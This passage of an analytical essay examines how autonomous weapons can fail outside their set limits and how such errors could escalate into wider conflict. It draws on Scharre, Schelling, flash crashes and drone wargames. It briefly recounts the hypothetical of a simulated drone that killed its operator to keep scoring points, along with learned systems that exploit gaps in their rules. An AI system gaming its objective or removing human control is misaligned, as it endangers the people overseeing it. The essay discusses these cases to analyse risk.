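Navigation errors are the best-documented failures. An enemy can jam satellite signals by drowning them out, or spoof them by sending false ones. Spoofing is harder for an operator to notice, because the display may still show the drone inside its zone after it has left.

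In spring 2026 Ukraine was attacking Russian oil sites near St Petersburg almost daily, and some of its drones came down in Finland and the Baltic states. One hit the smokestack of an Estonian power plant on 25 March, and another hit an empty oil tank in Rezekne, Latvia, on 7 May, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counts nine incidents in the three Baltic countries in 2025 and at least 15 in 2026 by 21 May. Russian electronic warfare probably caused the March crashes, according to *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026) by OSW, a Polish research institute. Russia was also jamming and spoofing heavily on 19 May, when a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone, probably Ukrainian, over Estonia, according to the Estonian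 Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026).

These were long-range attack drones, and nothing in Meduza's account suggests that they picked their own targets. The incidents are good evidence that an area limit can fail repeatedly in a real war. The consequences could be worse if a drone that crossed a border by mistake were also searching for something to attack.

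If a drone loses its radio link, its operator can no longer recall it or see what is going wrong, though the loss does not by itself send the drone over a border. Scharre, in his 2016 report on operational risk, recounts a case from the Kosovo war in 1999, when the crew of an American F-15E were steering a missile by remote control towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the missile's nose cleared and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, they turned the missile into an empty field, which they could not have done without a working link. Armed forces have the strongest reason to want autonomous weapons where they expect jamming, so recall is likely to be least dependable where they need it most.

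Any large program is practically certain to contain errors. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lower rate, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines of code would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most will never matter, and some will appear only in circumstances that nobody tested.

Recent tests have exposed a few faults. The YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet built to fly with crewed fighters, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Its manufacturer, General Atomics, said in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) reports that the autopilot was a new high-performance design. Flights resumed in May after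 software changes.

On 23 June 2025 a US Navy drone boat was under tow in a Californian harbour when its engine started. It accelerated past the towing boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent it.

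A weapon can also follow an order exactly and still do what the commander meant to forbid. Suppose a drone is ordered to attack warships "only inside the zone". The commander meant that the warship had to be inside, but the programmer applied the rule to the drone's position. The drone then fires from inside the zone at a ship outside it. Systems that learn by trial and error can find such gaps even if the programmer makes no mistake, because training reinforces whatever raises their score.

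The most famous military example of this is a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told in 2023 about a simulated drone. The drone earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator, who kept calling off its attacks. The story spread widely, but it was a thought experiment, as Demarest (2023) reported in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*. It describes a fault that a badly trained system could have, but it is not evidence that any drone has had it.

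An enemy who breaks into a weapon's software could rewrite or remove its limits. In 2015, two hackers showed that they could take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road. Spoofing is a partial takeover, since whoever sends the false signals has some influence over where the drone goes. Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had deliberately diverted the drones that reached Latvia in May, and the Kyiv Independent (2026) reports that Russia is redirecting drones towards NATO countries. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, instead treats the crossings as a side effect of Russia's air defences. The wreckage of a crashed drone may fit either explanation.

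Finally, machines can fail as a group even when each one works properly. In a swarm, each drone might be allowed to attack once and then pass any surviving target to the next. If smoke from a sinking ship makes the drones' sensors keep tracking it as a surviving target, ten drones could attack it in turn. Each would stay within its own limit, but the swarm would make ten attacks when the commander wanted only one.

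Software from different suppliers adds to the difficulty. In July 2025 a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, a boat from a rival manufacturer hit it and vaulted over its deck. A person with direct knowledge blamed this accident and the capsizing in June on a combination of human error and software failures, according to Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The failures included communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software that steered them.

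Opposing forces will know even less about each other's software. Scharre compares these forces to trading firms, which also keep their programs secret. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell nearly 10% within minutes. Researchers dispute what started the fall, but automated trading programs reacting to one another at least made it worse.

None of these machines chose its own targets outside its limits and kept attacking. The Kargu-2 drone in Libya comes closest in popular accounts, but whether it operated autonomously is disputed. Even if it did, it acted outside its limits only if it attacked something its operators had ruled out. The case for the hazard therefore extrapolates from documented faults to weapons with more freedom than most of the machines that had those faults.

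### How much damage can a weapon do before people regain control?

Scharre's 2016 argument was mainly about the consequences of a failure. He defined a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do between the time it started to fail and the time people could correct it. That harm depends on its warhead, what is nearby, how quickly it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to notice the failure and respond. He counted any behaviour the operator did not intend as a failure, so his argument also covers misread situations.

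To isolate the effect of autonomy, he compared four weapons that hunt for radar transmitters. Two of them exist, and two are hypothetical drones that could return to base. He assumed that all four had the same sensor and the same fault, which made them attack friendly or civilian objects:

| Weapon | Who selects the target? | Time in the air | Damage from the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | The operator | About 4.5 minutes | One wrong target, if one is in view |
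| Harpy, a single-use drone | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One wrong target from a wide area |
| Drone that asks for approval | The operator | Hours | The operator can halt further attacks |
| Fully autonomous drone | The weapon | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | Wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

The operator of a HARM or Harpy can also stop firing more after the first mistake, but Harpies already in the air may be impossible to recall.

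The number of weapons matters as much as their type, because identical machines usually have the same faults. Suppose a software update swaps the two sides of the border on the patrol drones' maps. Each drone then treats the neighbour's waters as its own zone and attacks a ship there every ten minutes. Headquarters needs 30 minutes to notice, work out the cause and get a recall order through. In that time, one drone makes three attacks and a fleet of 100 makes 300.

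In general, if *N* drones each attack once every *t* minutes and recall takes *T* minutes, they will make *N* × *T*/*t* attacks unless they run out of missiles first. With two missiles each, the fleet would stop at 200 attacks. If recall took 15 minutes, each drone would have time for only one attack, for a total of 100. If every drone carried six missiles and ten drones never received the recall order, the total would rise to 330, because those ten would keep attacking until they ran out of missiles.

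Thirty minutes may be too short an estimate when nobody understands the fault. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open, partly because its indicator light had also failed. With the same delay, each drone could attack 14 times, for a total of 1,400 attacks across the fleet, if the drones had enough missiles.

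How much human approval would reduce the damage depends on what the operators can see. If their screens had a correct map, most would refuse to attack in the neighbour's waters. If the screens used the same faulty map, all 100 operators might approve the first attack, and news of the damage might stop the second. That would mean 100 wrong attacks instead of 300. Scharre likewise claims that people acting as a fail-safe cannot always prevent a failure but can keep it from repeating.

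Scharre applies this to the Patriot. The day after a battery shot down the Tornado in 2003, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, so the danger had not passed. Scharre thinks a Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down far more friendly aircraft. That is likely, although people regained control only gradually, and the second shootdown, on 2 April, came after commanders had already taken precautions.

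None of this shows how often such failures will happen. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used the term "normal accidents" for failures in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. In these systems, small faults eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw, and the rate is hard to predict. Even a rare failure becomes likely over enough missions. If a drone has a one in 10,000 chance of leaving its limits on each mission, a force that flies 10,000 missions has a 63% chance of at least one such event. After 50,000 missions, the chance is over 99%.

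Scharre argues that a complex system may behave predictably and safely almost all the time, yet its operators may be unable to confirm that it will do so in every condition. A good record can therefore mislead a commander. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a page from a campaign against these weapons, calls them "dangerously unpredictable". Scharre considers that description a common misunderstanding, and his claim is easier to defend.

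Autonomous weapons could still do less harm on average if they failed rarely enough. In the example with the faulty map, a fleet that makes 300 wrong attacks per failure would have to fail less than a third as often as one that makes 100. That is possible, but an average would again not show how many of the attacks came at once.

### How does it differ from a deliberate attack?

Threats can deter a commander who is deciding whether to attack. If the neighbour warns that it will sink two ships for every one it loses, the commander may hold back. The warning cannot change what a drone with the wrong map does. It might discourage carelessness beforehand by giving the government a reason to test its drones for longer or keep them in port, but a government that is sure its drones are safe will not think the warning applies to it.

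A deliberate attack could also give the neighbour some evidence of what the other government wants and how much it will risk. An attack that nobody chose provides no such evidence, though the neighbour may still interpret it as a demand or the start of a war. The government that owns the drones cannot end the attacks by changing its policy, because it did not order them.

A fault in shared software can also affect many weapons at once, without anyone's cooperation. A navy that wants to attack 100 ships, by contrast, has to give orders to many officers and crews, some of whom may object or hesitate. Scharre gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters that crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computers shut down because of a software error that testing had missed, and the aircraft narrowly avoided disaster.

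The US Navy had a similar problem in May 2025, when it tried to launch 30 drone boats that used Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. More than a dozen rejected their instructions and idled, and personnel were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software was fixed. Reports also described two Altius drones that crashed in Air Force tests and an interceptor drone that started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that the reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

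Anduril's figure is a fair reply to the charge that its products rarely work, but it is less reassuring about shared faults, because one failed test in thousands can involve every boat in the water. These boats failed fairly safely by stopping, though they became an obstacle to other vessels. If the same fault had left them moving and armed, the Navy would have had more than a dozen uncontrolled weapons in one exercise.

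Responsibility is also harder to assign, a problem the campaign page calls an "accountability gap". A commander who deploys a weapon to commit a crime can be guilty of that crime, but blaming an operator for a machine's unforeseeable action would be legally difficult and arguably unfair. For the drones with the swapped map, the blame might lie with the programmer who made the file, the tester who passed it, the officer who launched the fleet, or all of them. If jamming had caused the crossing, the enemy would share the blame.

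This gap is narrower than it first appears. A government can accept responsibility even when no individual is guilty, as Ukraine did when it apologised to Finland for drones that it said Russian electronic warfare had thrown off course. A failure can also become foreseeable. Once four sailors have reported a fault in writing, an officer who launches the same boats without correcting it can hardly claim that the next failure was unforeseeable. But states may still disagree about whom to blame. After Ukrainian drones hit Rezekne, Latvia summoned a Russian diplomat on the grounds that the drones had flown in from Russia.

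Finally, approval of a weapon's planned use does not cover what it does outside the plan. A commander and a legal adviser might review the patrol and decide that attacks on foreign warships inside the zone are lawful and worth the risk, without having considered the ferry route, the fishing grounds or the naval base outside it. Scharre notes that launching a Harpy is itself a decision to use force, since the weapon cannot come back. A drone that can return may go on patrol in peacetime, and if it has permission to fire, its actions may in effect determine whether hostilities begin.

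To approve the risk of the drones leaving their limits along with the plan, reviewers would need to know how often it will happen, and they would struggle to get a reliable figure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000 missions, testers would need about 30,000 missions without a breach, all in conditions like those of real use. They might have to repeat all the tests for a new version of the software.

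### How does it differ from a misreading?

A weapon that misreads its target needs a different fix from one that acts outside its limits. Better target recognition would save the misread fishing boat, but it would make the drone with the swapped map more dangerous, because the drone would more reliably find real warships in the neighbour's waters.

Limits also contain the damage from misreadings. If a drone with poor recognition stays in its zone, attacks only once and stops after two hours, it can sink at most one boat, which must be in the zone during that time. If those limits fail too, the drone can misidentify any boat within range and keep firing until it runs out of missiles. A commander who accepts some risk of misreading usually assumes that the limits will hold.

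Writers on the subject often treat misreading a situation and acting outside limits as one problem. Klare (2018), reviewing Scharre's book *Army of None*, reports a worry that robots will behave like "rogue soldiers". The examples are machines that fail to tell civilians from combatants or that fire on friendly forces after mistaking them for the enemy. Those machines have misread the situation but may still be acting within their limits. A weapon that fails to respond to a recall order is more like a rogue soldier, though it has no motive to disobey.

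### Mines, stray missiles and the number of deaths

Sceptics can fairly object that weapons have long escaped their users' control. Sea mines break loose and drift, and missiles miss. In March 2022 a Tu-141, an old jet-powered drone, flew into Croatia, according to The War Zone's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War*. Armed forces already treat some lost drones much like mines. Romanian navy divers destroyed a drifting Sea Baby, a drone boat, off Constanța in December 2025, according to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *A maritime drone has been neutralized in the Black Sea*. In August 2026 they destroyed two drifting Gerbera aerial drones that may have carried explosives, the ministry announced.

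The hazard is old, and states have long treated it as separate from deliberate attack. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. That rule addressed the loss of control, whatever the minelayer had intended. Scharre credits the researcher John Borrie with the idea that a group of armed drones that no longer respond to commands could amount to "accidental mining" of a large area, since everyone would have to keep clear even if no drone ever fired.

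Autonomy can increase the damage one failure does. A mine explodes once and usually stays in place or drifts slowly, and a missile like the HARM flies for a few minutes. An autonomous drone could search for most of a day and attack several times, and a single update could introduce the same fault into every drone in a fleet. However, mines can remain dangerous for decades, while a drone runs out of fuel.

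Another objection is that weapons kill far more people when they work as their users intend, so an effort to save the most lives in a war should begin with the attacks that governments order. This is true, and the recent malfunctions have been mild by comparison. The YFQ-42A crash injured nobody, and the captain of the capsized boat declined medical attention. The sea drone carrying explosives that fishermen found on the Greek island of Lefkada in May 2026 did not go off. Investigators believe that a technical failure took it off course, according to Reuters' *Greek probe finds suspected Ukrainian sea drone lost course after malfunction* (2026), though Ukraine denies that the drone was Ukrainian. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung says that relatively few of the hundreds of drones Ukraine has launched towards north-western Russia have strayed into neighbouring countries.

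The death toll is low partly because few weapons are yet free to choose targets over a wide area for hours, so it may rise as armed forces field more of them. Wartime death tolls are also a poor guide to the risk at a border in peacetime. If both governments want to avoid a fight, neither will order an attack, so faults in their weapons account for a much larger share of the ways shooting could start.

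## How can one machine error grow into a wider conflict?

An attack caused by a machine error doesn't have to lead to war. If a patrol drone sinks a fishing boat by mistake, the outcome depends on how the two governments respond, and at first neither may know what happened.

### What each side knows after the first attack

The neighbour cannot tell from the wreck whether somebody ordered the attack, the drone made an error or a larger attack has begun. The state that operates the drone holds the evidence that would settle the question, such as the drone's orders and software logs.

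The drone's owner may be even more confused. The software mislabelled the boat, so headquarters received a message that the drone had destroyed a warship inside the authorised zone. If the neighbour telephones, the duty officer will say, and believe, that the drone sank a warship. The neighbour knows that no warship was there and may well conclude that the officer is lying. If it then sends jets to protect its other boats, the drone's owner sees warplanes approaching after what it believes was a lawful act of defence. Johnson warns that a state can mistake a threatened rival's aggressive response for unprovoked hostility, and expects digital technology to leave less time to calm things down.

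Both governments could learn more by waiting, but each has reason to fear the delay. If the sinking was the start of an attack, the neighbour could, while investigating, lose more boats or the radars it needs to defend itself. The drone's owner has seen the jets and may fear losing its drones on the ground.

### Why a claim of machine error may not convince

Suppose the drone's owner finds the fault within an hour and admits it. The admission is weak evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would probably say the same. In an example with invented numbers, the neighbour first thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. If it expects an innocent government always to report the error and a guilty one to claim an error 90% of the time, the admission should lower its estimate only to about 28%.

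Actions that a guilty government would rather avoid are more persuasive. Suppose the owner grounds every patrol drone and hands over the logs, and that 80% of innocent governments would do this but only 20% of guilty ones. The neighbour's estimated probability of guilt should then fall from 30% to about 10%. But an innocent government also has reasons to refuse. The logs may reveal how the drone recognises targets, which would help an enemy deceive it, and grounding the fleet leaves the border unwatched during a crisis.

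Shared software can also make a true explanation hard to believe. If the government announces at ten o'clock that a single drone malfunctioned, and another drone with the same fault sinks a second boat at half past ten, the neighbour has little reason to believe the next announcement.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard account of how two sides that both want peace can still end up fighting. In his RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this could happen even to rational players. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

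Schelling modeled this as a game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, and two simultaneous attacks are worth 0. A side that attacks by surprise gets *h*, and its victim gets −*h*. With *h* = 0.5, both sides prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack. But each side has some chance, *P*, of attacking when it should not, perhaps because its leaders are irrational or because someone attacks by mistake. Both sides know these chances.

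Suppose a state puts its rival's *P* at 20%. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 from waiting and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from attacking, so it waits. At 60%, the payoffs are 0.1 from waiting and 0.2 from attacking, so it attacks. In general, the state attacks when *P* exceeds 1 − *h*, which is 50% in this example.

Schelling found that fear of the other side's fear does not turn a small risk of attack into a large one if both players are fully rational and know each other's chances. If both chances are below the tipping point, each side can see that neither has reason to attack. If either chance is above it, both attack at once.

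In this game, a machine error can cause a war by raising the victim's estimate of *P*. A rise from 5% to 30% does not cause one, but a smaller rise from 45% to 55% does. Sinking the same boat is therefore much more dangerous between states that already half expect an attack.

The tipping point also depends on how much a side gains by striking first. If *h* is 0.9, a 10% chance of attack is enough to start a war. Weapons that can destroy much of a rival's force before it reacts therefore make every error more dangerous, including errors by other weapons. Forces that can survive a surprise attack make errors less dangerous. If a surprise attack worth 0.9 worked only half the time, the tipping point would rise to 55%.

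Schelling found that fears could multiply if each side had an imperfect warning system. Such a system may miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one, and reducing one error usually means accepting more of the other. A side that becomes more afraid will set its system to react to weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a good reason to make its own system more sensitive. Schelling compared this to the nervousness of two armed people facing each other, although the warning systems can have this effect without anyone panicking.

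In a modern version, the neighbour might respond to the sinking by letting its coastal battery fire at any track the software rates as at least 80% likely to be hostile, instead of 95%. This puts the patrol drones in more danger, so their owner lowers their threshold too. Whether this cycle settles depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose that whenever one side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by one percentage point, the other side's rises by half a point. An initial rise of one point then grows to about 1.3 points. If each side responds with 0.9 points, it grows to about 5.3, and if each responds with a full point or more, it never settles. These figures are invented to illustrate Schelling's condition for stability.

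### From flash crash to flash war

People change settings like these over hours or days. If software could return fire without human approval, a similar cycle might run in seconds. Scharre's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) describes the danger of a flash war, a hypothetical fight in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. The name comes from flash crashes, in which trading programs have caused share prices to fall sharply within minutes.

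The best-known flash crash happened on 6 May 2010. The main US share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff at the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the sequence of events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

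At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. They soon began reselling the contracts, which raised the trading volume and so made the fund's program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them back and forth with each other, but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The price fell by 1.7% in that period.

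The regulators' account gives no sign that any of these programs malfunctioned. The fund's program followed its instructions, which combined badly with everyone else's. Two opposing air-defence systems could likewise pass every test separately and still react badly to each other, because neither side can test its software against the other's.

CME Group (2010), which ran the futures exchange, disputed the emphasis on the fund. It calculated that the fund made less than 5% of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME had an interest in defending its customer and its market, but the regulators agreed with it that an automatic pause in trading ended the fall. The exchange's computers stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds at 2:45:28. Buyers came back during the pause, and prices soon began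 to recover.

Other pauses did harm. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and their withdrawal left some shares with almost no buyers or sellers. Many trades went through at a penny a share or less, or at prices as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their level before the worst of the crash. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule for such cases. Every US exchange had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

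Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that war has no good way to call a timeout. A stock exchange can halt all trading at once because every trade passes through its computers, but a state can switch off only its own weapons, and its rival may use the pause to attack. The sinking of a boat also can't be undone the way an exchange can cancel a bad trade.

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a battlefield version of the stock market's circuit breaker. A treaty would require all AI systems to pause or scale back attacks if a measure of escalation rose too quickly. The measure might combine the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. They acknowledge that combat has no central authority like an exchange, and that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the pause. The measure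 would also be hard to calculate in time, because the two sides may not even agree on how many drones are in the air, whereas everyone in a market can see a share price.

### An invented example: 237-fold growth in a minute

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows why the strength of each reply matters so much. Two automated forces take turns firing, with one reply every two seconds, or 30 in a minute. Each reply is *r* times as strong as the attack it answers, so the *n*th reply is *r*ⁿ times as strong as the first attack.

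| Strength of each reply (*r*) | After 10 seconds | After 30 seconds | After 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 15 | 237 |

If the two sides take turns replying every two seconds, each with 1.2 times the force it received, a commander who needs 30 seconds to stop the exchange faces replies about 15 times as strong as the original attack. After a minute, the replies are about 237 times as strong. If each side replies with only 0.8 times the force it received, the exchange dies out.

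*r* can be above 1 even if neither side wants escalation. If both sides program their systems to reply with equal force, but the sensors overestimate incoming attacks by 20%, *r* will be 1.2. One restrained side can still stop the growth. If one side's factor is 1.2 and the other's is 0.8, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 0.96, and the exchange shrinks by almost half in a minute.

The exchange grows because each reply uses more force than the last, whatever the speed. If two governments took turns replying once an hour, each time with 1.2 times the force of the previous reply, the force would also grow 237-fold, but over 30 hours. They would have 30 chances to notice the pattern and choose a smaller reply. Automated forces would make the same 30 replies before most officials had heard about the first shot.

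The model doesn't limit how many missiles each side has. If the first attack were one missile, the two sides would have to fire about 1,400 in a minute, and few forces that meet at a sea border have that many ready. The model also ignores travel times and lets launchers keep firing back after they have been hit. It keeps *r* constant, although a real force might hold back as the danger grows, or suddenly do much more after a hit on its home territory. Finally, it treats force as a single number, but a government may care more about what the missiles hit and whether anyone died than about how many arrived.

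### Time to decide and the choice not to retaliate

Physical distance is one reason to doubt that a battle would move as fast as a stock market. A missile just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second, so it takes 100 seconds to travel 30 kilometres. If each side waited for the previous missile to land, 30 replies over that distance would take 50 minutes. To reply every two seconds, the forces would have to be within about 600 metres of each other. A warship at 30 knots moves less than a kilometre in a minute.

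Distance gives less protection if a system retaliates when it detects a launch, since software can do that within seconds, while the first missile is still in the air. Cyberattacks and jamming take almost no time to arrive, though their effects are often easier to reverse than a missile's.

Most of today's automated defences also intercept attacks rather than strike back. Scharre notes that since at least the 1980s, forces have had systems that can shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a person. Shooting down a missile doesn't harm the ship that fired it, so the other side's software has no new attack to respond to. A flash war would need automated forces that respond by attacking launchers, ships or bases. Armies don't fight this way now, and Scharre thought that large-scale fighting between machines might take several decades to arrive. Governments that put speed first could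 bring it sooner.

Leaders can also decide not to retaliate. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) contrasts two Russian losses in 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. The next month, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, but the two countries did not go to war. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people. The United States mobilised a large force, but those two countries did not go to war either.

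Of these cases, the closest to an attack outside set limits came during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without Moscow's permission. President John F. Kennedy did not strike back at once, but told his advisers that the United States should bomb the missile sites if they fired on more planes. The attack did not lead to war, even at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War. But Kennedy's restraint depended on there being no second attack, and a machine fault that affects a whole fleet could cause one within minutes.

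### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used wargames to test whether losing a drone leads to less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as a planning cell at a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend to a senior commander how to respond.

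Every team received nearly the same scenario. The fictional country Katunia is in a territorial dispute with Dakastan, an American ally. Katunia fires a surface-to-air missile that destroys an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. The aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone for four teams and an MC-12 plane for the other three, who were told that its crew of four had died.

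| Result | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crewed plane |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended sending forces to the crash site | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone joked about it, and one agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But they still wanted to deter further attacks. One team proposed a show of force. Another planned to send fighter escorts with future drones and threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again. The escorts would make that team's restraint less useful, because the next missile might kill a pilot.

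The split between the two groups was complete, but seven games is a small sample. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever the type of aircraft, the chance that all three would end up in the crewed-plane games was one in 35. Lin-Greenberg did not treat the games as a statistical test, and backed them up with a survey experiment on 158 US military officers. On average, the officers also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

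The players were Americans with military backgrounds, and none were elected leaders. Nobody played Katunia, so the games measured one side's first response rather than a full exchange. Lin-Greenberg also notes that repeated losses could provoke a stronger reply. In a separate wargame, he found that leaders may be more willing to shoot at drones when they expect little retaliation. So there could be more incidents, though each might be less dangerous.

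The wargame results are easy to misapply to machine error because they concern a government that has lost a drone, whereas in the fishing-boat case a drone killed the neighbour's crew. The neighbour is closer to the teams that lost the MC-12, all of which wanted to strike back. The wargames are reassuring about a stray drone that the neighbour shoots down after it crosses the border, but much less so if the drone kills someone first.

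Lin-Greenberg has since written a book on drones and crises. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he finds that drones make states willing to use force in more situations, but the resulting confrontations do not necessarily escalate. He considers the effects of greater drone autonomy an open question.

### The American drone that Iran shot down in 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone near the entrance to the Persian Gulf. The drone was a version of the RQ-4 Global Hawk and cost about $130 million. Bloomberg's *Trump Suggests Iran's Downing of U.S. Drone Wasn't Intentional* (2019) reports that the two governments disagreed about whether it had been over Iranian or international waters.

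The two governments also disagreed about whether Iran had meant to shoot down the drone. Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had shot down a spy drone, according to RFE/RL (2019), and a senior American officer described the attack as an attempt to disrupt US surveillance. Yet Trump, then in his first term, found it hard to believe that Iran had acted intentionally and suggested that somebody "loose and stupid" had made a mistake, as PBS (2019) reported. He was offering Iran an excuse that it had not made for itself, which suggests that whether a government accepts error as an excuse depends partly on whether it wants to fight.

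Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, which he said made "a big, big difference". Even so, the United States prepared to strike Iranian radars and missile batteries within about a day. A senior official said that planes were in the air and ships in position when they were ordered to stand down, according to USIP, a US-funded peace institute. Trump said he had stopped the attack ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him that it would kill about 150 people. He said that so many deaths would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft (Fortune, 2019). Accounts differ on whether he had already approved the attack. DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019) reports his statement that he had not.

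Iranian officials told Reuters that Trump had warned them overnight, through Oman, of an imminent attack but had said that he opposed war and wanted talks, according to The Algemeiner's *Trump Says He Aborted Retaliatory Strike to Spare Iranian Lives*. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of air strikes.

The case supports Lin-Greenberg's finding that governments treat the loss of a machine differently, but it also shows that this difference may give little protection against escalation. None of the wargame teams that lost a drone recommended strikes, while the real government came within minutes of killing some 150 people, if Trump's account is accurate. The strikes were called off because a leader asked about casualties late in the process and had the authority and time to change course. An automated reply would have stopped only if someone had thought of that question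 in advance and written the answer into its rules.

### When could an error spread?

Delegated authority is the condition that matters most for a flash war, in which the two sides' weapons answer each other within seconds. Both sides must let their software attack the other's forces without human approval, not just intercept missiles. Software that can only recommend a reply has to wait for a person, however fast it works. If one side lets its weapons strike back on their own and the other requires human approval, the exchange can go only one round before a person has to decide.

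People have also been able to follow vague orders that are hard to program. Scharre's example is an order to soldiers to defend themselves without starting a war. They may not know exactly what that means, but they can use their judgement when a strange drone appears. Scharre acknowledges that AI systems may learn to do this too. Software can also follow stricter rules than a frightened crew would, such as never firing across the border, and a reliable rule like that would keep the reaction factor below 1. Delegation is therefore most dangerous when a commander sets the software to respond to an attack with equal or greater force, or to fire on weak evidence.

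Officers have less time to react when opposing forces are close together. Two drone fleets a few hundred metres apart can hit each other within seconds, while a subsonic missile would take more than a quarter of an hour to travel between fleets 300 kilometres apart. Close contact also makes errors more likely, because an ordinary turn by one drone may look like an attack.

Prior tension affects people as well as machines. In Schelling's game it brings both sides closer to the tipping point, and in practice it leads commanders to lower firing thresholds and delegate more. It can create the other conditions just when an error would do the most harm. Tension also makes escalation plausible without any automated reply. A neighbour that has lost a fishing crew and expects an invasion may bomb the drones' airfield the next morning, after hours of discussion among people who have all misunderstood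 the sinking.

That slower route is more likely today because humans still make most decisions about retaliation. The extra time helps only if officials use it to check the facts, as they did before the planned boarding of the Chinese ship. A flash war becomes plausible if rivals in a crisis keep armed systems close together and both let their software return fire. Even then, the first minutes might destroy only the ships and drones within range. Whether the fighting became a war would depend on how governments responded after losing ships and crews for reasons they could not yet explain.

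## What do wargames and simulations show?

No government has yet had to respond to a clash between automated forces, so researchers use games to study how governments might respond. In some games, people play the rival governments. In more recent ones, language models play the governments or advise them. Games let researchers follow an escalation step by step, but the designer decides much of what can happen.

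### RAND's game with automated forces

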